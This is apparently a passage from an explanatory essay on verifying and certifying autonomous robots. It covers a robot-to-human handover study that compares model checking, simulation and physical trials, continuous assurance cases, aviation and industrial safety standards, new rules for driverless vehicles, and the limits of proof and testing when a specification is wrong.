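Their robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg and holds it out. The person looks at the leg, takes hold of it and pulls gently. The robot checks the person's gaze, the pressure on its fingers and the position of the person's hand, and lets go only if all three are right. The researchers set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a laboratory.

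They began with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They had no data on the sensors, so they guessed that each was right 95% of the time. PRISM gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%, because the modelled robot kept checking its sensors for up to 100 seconds and nearly always got three good readings in that time.

Next they ran the robot's real control code in a simulator, where only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the table leg, which the PRISM model didn't allow for. To see which was more accurate, the researchers had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, and the robot dropped it three times. The PRISM model was therefore wrong to leave out drops, but the simulator greatly overstated how often they happen.

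Then ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers after some practice, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. According to video and sensor logs, the robot dropped the leg in two of the 12 failures. In seven others, the person pulled too gently for the robot to detect, and in the remaining three, the motion-tracking system briefly lost the object.

The researchers first corrected the simulator. They replaced default values for weight and friction with realistic ones, made the simulated tracking lose the object at the observed rate, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error. In 500 new simulations, 87.8% of handovers succeeded. One run revealed a new fault, in which the motion planner failed to respond in time and the control program crashed because it had no code to handle that case. A hundred physical trials could easily have missed a fault that appeared once in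 500 simulations.

The PRISM model took more work. When the researchers entered the measured sensor failure rates, the result was still almost 100%. Those rates were failures per handover, but the model applied them to each reading and let the robot try again. Allowing one reading per sensor in each handover brought the result down to 90.0%. Adding the 2% chance of dropping the leg gave 88.2%, and adding the planner fault gave 88.0%. The final result is simply a product:

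0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

All three methods now agreed to within 0.2 percentage points, but this is only limited confirmation, because the first three factors come from the same 100 trials that the product is compared with. The researchers had also tuned the simulator to those trials. In addition, 88 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 94%. That whole range is below the 95% target, so the researchers can conclude that the robot misses the target with people like these volunteers, most of whom worked in robotics. To test the corrected models properly, they would have to predict the results of new trials, perhaps with people who had never used a robot.

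The disagreements were more valuable than the final agreement because they exposed a missing failure mode, a confusion between two kinds of failure rate, and a crash. Webster and colleagues did not repeat the process for their other requirements, where some disagreements remain. One requirement limits the speed of the robot's hand when it is within 10 centimetres of a person. The robot always complied in the experiments, but the simulations never tested the requirement because the simulated person never came that close. The PRISM model contained no distances or speeds, so it couldn't represent the requirement.

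### Regenerating the argument after a change

An assurance case goes out of date when somebody changes the robot, as the rain example shows. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for keeping an assurance case current through design, operation and later updates. Its example is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation.

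A component called the safety wrapper stands between the robot's navigation software and its motors. It lets the robot drive at full speed in Patrol mode, slows it in Caution mode when radiation passes a first threshold, and stops it in Emergency Retrieval mode when radiation passes a second. The robot then waits for people to recover it.

The researchers modelled the wrapper in RoboChart, a language that describes robot software as state machines, and checked it with the model checker FDR4. FDR4 compares the sequences of events the wrapper can produce with those a specification allows. One specification requires a full-speed command after a safe radiation reading, a slow command after a warning and a stop command after a critical reading. FDR4 also showed that the wrapper, which has 209 states in this analysis, never gets stuck.

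RoboChart doesn't cover chance events, so the researchers built a second model in PRISM. In this model, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone at each move. If it reaches its next stop, it has an 8% chance of a warning-level reading there and a 2% chance of a critical one. PRISM calculates quantities such as the probability that the robot completes its patrol.

A plugin then turns the PRISM results into part of an assurance case. Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, the plugin runs PRISM and writes a new argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing assurance cases. The top goal is that the robot satisfies all the properties. Each property has its own goal below that, linked to its formula and to PRISM's result. Editing the model does not trigger the plugin, so the engineer must save the property file again to update the argument.

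| Phase | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Both models, their verification, and automatic arguments from PRISM results | Automatic arguments from RoboChart results, which engineers now link by hand |
| Operation | Labels that engineers add to the argument by hand, to mark where a monitor belongs | Monitors that reopen a goal when an assumption fails or confidence in it drops too low |
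| Later updates | Labels for the cost of replacing each piece of evidence | Tools that find the goals an update affects and plan new proofs or tests for them |

The framework is therefore continuous only on paper so far, and the nuclear robot is an illustrative scenario, not a machine in service. The plugin does remove a real source of error, because nobody has to copy results into the argument by hand. But it can't tell whether a formula means what its description says. Abeywickrama and colleagues list a property that is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The printed formula is

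P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

where F means "eventually", rad = 1 is a warning-level reading and sw = 1 is Caution mode. It requires every mission, with probability 1, to reach a state that combines the two. With the probabilities in the model, about seven missions in ten never get a warning-level reading, so the formula is false even if the wrapper works perfectly. The description calls for something closer to

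G (rad = 1 → F sw ≥ 1),

which says that after any warning the robot eventually leaves Patrol mode. The printed model would violate this formula too, because nothing in it makes the robot wait for the wrapper to react before it moves on and takes a new reading. A person has to notice such things, and would find it easier with the formula next to the claim it supports, as the generated argument shows it.

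### Where proof may replace tests

Aviation has the clearest rules on replacing one kind of evidence with the other. The aircraft software standard DO-178C appeared in 2011 together with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. DO-178C lists objectives that developers must meet, with more objectives for more critical software. DO-333 lets them meet some of these by proof, including many that would otherwise need tests of individual functions. The method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption.

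Proofs don't provide code coverage because they don't execute the program. When tests leave code unexecuted, the gap may reveal a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose. Developers who replace tests with proofs therefore have to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. They also have to show that anything they prove about the source code still holds after compilation.

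Under DO-333, developers must still test the software on the computer that will fly. An equivalent standard for the yard robot would let a proof of the braking rule replace thousands of tests at different speeds and distances, but the engineers would still have to drive the finished robot at a crate.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels by how much risk they have to remove, and recommends techniques for each level. For software verification, it highly recommends both static analysis and dynamic testing from the second level up, but formal proof only at the fourth. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to explain why. The standard also accepts a record of successful use as evidence for existing software, if the developer can show that the earlier use was similar enough.

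Nobody knows how much each required technique contributes. Jackson notes that companies with burdensome procedures seem to produce more dependable software, though there is little evidence that the procedures are the reason. He suggests that such companies attract and reward careful people.

### Rules for robots and driverless vehicles

ISO 3691-4, revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks and is the closest match for the yard robot. It relies on dependable safety components and on physical tests, in which cylinders stand in for a person's leg and for a person lying on the ground. It excludes trucks that work in areas open to people who don't know about the hazards, so a yard that visitors cross may fall outside it. Factory robot arms have a separate standard, ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from January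 2027, adds outside assessment for safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning.

The rules for driverless road vehicles are newer, and most have yet to take effect.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's GB 44497-2024, on recording data during automated driving | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| China's GB 44721-2026, on the safety of automated driving systems | Published on 30 July 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
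| Revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law | First reading in August 2026, not yet law |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026, but countries still have to put it into their own law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force, because countries can object until 30 January 2027 |

The two UN texts are built around the safety case. Regulators chose this approach over a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, said that the rules depend more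 on these measures and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Countries count as having adopted Regulation No. 185 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for cars and trucks that drive themselves, either with a driver ready to take over (Level 3) or without one in defined conditions (Level 4). *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes three layers of checks. Assessors review the company's ability to manage safety, audit its safety dossier, and have a third party confirm the results through simulation, track tests and road tests. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver.

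Fatal crashes are too rare for confirmatory tests to establish that last requirement for them, so assessors will have to rely on the dossier and on what happens once the cars are on the road. The summary doesn't list formal proof among the required methods, though a manufacturer could include one in its dossier.

None of these road rules would cover the yard robot. Chinese cities are writing their own rules for small delivery and cleaning vehicles, and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists a set from Yantai that took effect in May 2026. The draft traffic law would leave such vehicles to separate national measures. It would require cars to be tested for compliance with traffic rules, and would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations that occur while a car drives itself.

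### Proof, experience or both

Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots, because these robots rely on complex decision-making and work where mistakes can kill. Jackson reaches a similar view by considering what evidence costs. Testing may be cheapest when modest confidence is enough, but it becomes prohibitively expensive as the required confidence rises, while a single invariant covers an infinite number of test cases. This argument is strong for the robot's braking rule but fails for the camera, because nobody can write the theorem that would need to be proved.

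People who rely on tests and service experience can point out that these include everything, even hazards nobody thought to specify. Waymo's injury figures come from real streets, and no proof could have produced them. But people must be exposed to the risk before there is any experience to record, and that experience may not apply to a new version of the software or a new city. It also depends on honest and comparable records. In the interview with 肖, Sifakis complained that the United States usually lets manufacturers publish their own statistics, without clear rules on how to demonstrate safety. He thinks China's compliance testing may slow the technology but will be an advantage in the long run.

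Kress-Gazit and colleagues take the third position, that no single technique is reliable enough and engineers need a combination. The handover study supports them, because each of its three methods revealed something the others had missed. But requiring both kinds of evidence for every part would waste effort. Once the yard robot's engineers have proved the arithmetic of the braking rule for all speeds, they gain little by testing it at a thousand of them and much more by testing the numbers that go into it, such as the braking strength and the sensor error. DO-333 divides the work in much the same way.

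### One specification behind both

A proof and a set of tests often check the same specification, in which case they aren't fully independent evidence of safety. If that specification is wrong, both can succeed on a dangerous robot. Even if the A320's developers had proved that their software blocked reverse thrust whenever the wheels weren't turning, and it had passed a million tests of the same requirement, the aircraft would still have left the runway.

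Suppose the yard robot's engineers see a 10% chance that the braking program has a fault and a 2% chance that its specification is wrong. The proof misses one fault in 20, the tests miss one in ten, and these misses are independent. The chance that the program has a fault and that it escapes both methods is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005,

or 0.05%. The chance of a wrong specification is still about 2%, because a program that meets a wrong specification passes both. It is now 40 times as large as the chance of an undetected fault, and more proofs or tests of the same kind can't reduce it.

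Webster and colleagues ran into this problem with the requirement that the robot must hand over the object if the person is ready. In the simulator, they had coded "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready". The simulated robot met this requirement in all 446 tests that triggered the check. In the experiments, people judged whether the volunteer was ready by watching, using video where necessary, and the robot failed the requirement in 10 of 98 cases. The simulator's check could not have revealed a sensor error because it relied on the sensors' reports to decide whether the person was ready. The researchers found the mistake only because they had expressed the requirement separately for each method. If they had used the simulator's definition everywhere, the results from all three methods would have agreed.

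Having several teams formalise a requirement independently helps with mistakes in translation, but it can't correct a requirement that was already wrong in English. Three teams could each formalise "stop before anything the range sensor detects" correctly, and the robot would still drive down the steps, which the sensor doesn't detect. Different people also tend to make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 versions of one program.

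The engineers can get more independent evidence from someone who hasn't read the specification. A forklift driver who works in the yard could watch the robot for a day and note every moment that looks dangerous, and the engineers could then check whether the specification forbids each one. Reports of injuries and near misses are also independent of the specification, because people make them whether or not the robot broke a rule.
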